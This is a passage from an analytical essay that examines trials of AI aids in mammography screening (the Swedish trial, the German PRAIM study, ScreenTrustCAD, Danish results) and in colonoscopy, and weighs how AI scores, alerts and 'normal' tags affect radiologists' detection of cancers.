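Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading and no increase in false alarms. Judged by hits and false alarms, their discrimination improved, which the first generation of software never achieved in practice.

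The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = .41), although the university promised "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse.

The evidence for an improvement in the hit rate is stronger (p = .031). The hit rate is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. It was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its hit rate would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

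The two groups were large and randomly assigned, so they should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Without AI, doctors would probably have found some of these at the next screening or later, and finding them earlier may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were early-stage invasive cancers. This favors the AI, because the older software had mostly increased detection of carcinoma in situ.

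### What the score could do without any marks

Radiologists might have achieved much of this without the marks, because the score changes how common cancer is in each pile of images. Imaging Technology News (2025) quotes the researchers as wanting "to introduce a beneficial bias" by telling radiologists how likely cancer was before they read an examination.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the software used in the Swedish trial on mammograms from women outside the trial. The software gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. At that rate, if six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find and one examination in ten gets the top score, cancer appears in about 5% of the top-scoring examinations and in fewer than 0.1% of the rest. People miss fewer targets when targets are more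 common, so the score alone could make radiologists search the top group longer and report doubtful findings more readily.

The same effect should make radiologists less careful with the other 90% of examinations, which are read by only one radiologist instead of two and usually have fewer marked regions. The same software gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half would have gone to a single radiologist with a lower, reassuring score.

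The Swedish trial shows no sign of a large harm on low-scoring exams, but it could hardly have detected a modest one. Of the 93 interval cancers in a group like the control group, about 51 would have had a low score. If 31% of those were visible to radiologists in hindsight, as in the Swiss study, a careful reader might have caught 16 of them. A 50% increase in such misses would add eight interval cancers, which is well within the range of chance.

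### A warning after the first reading

The German study PRAIM is more informative about marks because it kept the parts of its workflow more separate. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Two radiologists read every examination, with or without the AI.

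The software, made by the company Vara, put the tag "normal" on the examinations it rated least suspicious, which were more than half. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious region. The radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the alert. The software marked no regions in other examinations.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and recalled about the same share of women (3.7% and 3.8%). The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software. Some used it to get quickly through the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment widened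 the difference from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways, including a test with a pretend intervention, which showed almost no effect, as it should. The result is still weaker evidence than random assignment would give, and Vara employed some of the researchers.

The alert has a record of its own:

| The alert in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
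| Suspicious enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw it, having found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

At least one alert in eleven pointed to a woman with cancer. Alerts that accurate give users good reason to look again, whereas users of the early American software had learned not to. Of the recalls that followed an alert, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 15% of all recalls.

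Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is probably true of the radiologist who saw the alert, but each woman had a second reader, who might have reported the cancer without help. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alert could account for most of the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000, or for much less.

This is the best field evidence that showing people a location in an image can help them, but it covers only one kind of mark, which appears late, rarely, and only when the person and the aid disagree. Late boxes also worked better for the students Kunar tested. It is still unclear how much of the alert's benefit came from the location rather than the warning, since a "look again" message with no location might have recovered some of the same cancers.

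Radiologists rejected about 1,150 alerts. Some of the women whose exams triggered them may have had cancers that the radiologist looked at and dismissed, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

PRAIM also provides rare evidence of how radiologists in ordinary practice handle cancers that an aid has missed. The software rated every examination, including those in the control group, where neither radiologist used it, so both groups include examinations it rated "normal".

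| Examinations the software rated "normal" | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by a panel because a reader was suspicious | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

In the last row, radiologists seem to have missed more of the cancers that the machine left unmarked. They found just over half as many cancers per 100,000 when at least one of them had the tag on screen as when neither did. By a simple calculation, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 15.

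The rows above it suggest the opposite. If the tag had made radiologists less careful, they should have sent fewer of these women to the panel, but they sent and recalled slightly more. The two groups of women may have differed, since radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. Some radiologists reading control-group examinations may also have seen the tag in their list of cases before switching programs.

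Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the loss would be small, at about six cancers per 100,000 women screened, compared with an estimated gain of about 100. That balance would be much better than in the laboratory experiments, mainly because the software so rarely tagged a detectable cancer as normal. However, the figures can't include cancers that both radiologists overlooked. Radiologists also read tagged examinations faster, spending a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't time the control group, so nobody knows how much of that speed came from the tag and how much from the images being easy.

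The extra cancers found in PRAIM were also less clearly worth finding than those in the Swedish trial. Detection of carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

### AI that radiologists don't see

Other programmes have had good results without showing radiologists the AI's output while they search. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read mammograms without knowing the AI's score, and an examination with a high enough score went to a panel even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus the AI did better than ordinary reading. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI also found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

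In that arrangement the AI can't distract or reassure anyone during the first reading, so the person's errors and the software's stay more independent, which is preferable in theory. The gain over two radiologists was smaller than in the Swedish trial or PRAIM. This could mean that scores and marks help radiologists more than a silent extra reader can, but it could equally reflect different software, thresholds and patients.

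*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, while false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6% and radiologists' workload fell by a third. These results match the pattern of Aid B in the earlier table and strongly support using AI in screening, but like the previous results, they don't establish that the marks caused the improvement.

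### Boxes on live video

Colonoscopy is the other field with strong evidence from randomised trials, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The doctor draws a camera slowly back through the bowel while software puts a box around anything on the video that resembles a polyp. Here the box appears during the search and disappears when the camera moves on.

Mammography software analyzes the whole image, even if the radiologist doesn't. Colonoscopy software analyzes only what the doctor points the camera at, so it can't box a polyp behind a fold unless the doctor looks there. If boxes made doctors hurry or inspect the folds less carefully, the doctor and the software would miss the same polyps. A box can still help the doctor notice a polyp that crosses the screen while they are looking at another part of it, much as a warning helps someone watching for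 a brief signal.

The usual measure of success in colonoscopy is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. This rate is poorly suited to showing whether highlighting makes doctors miss unmarked adenomas, because a doctor who removes one marked adenoma and overlooks two unmarked ones in the same patient scores the same as a doctor who removes all three.
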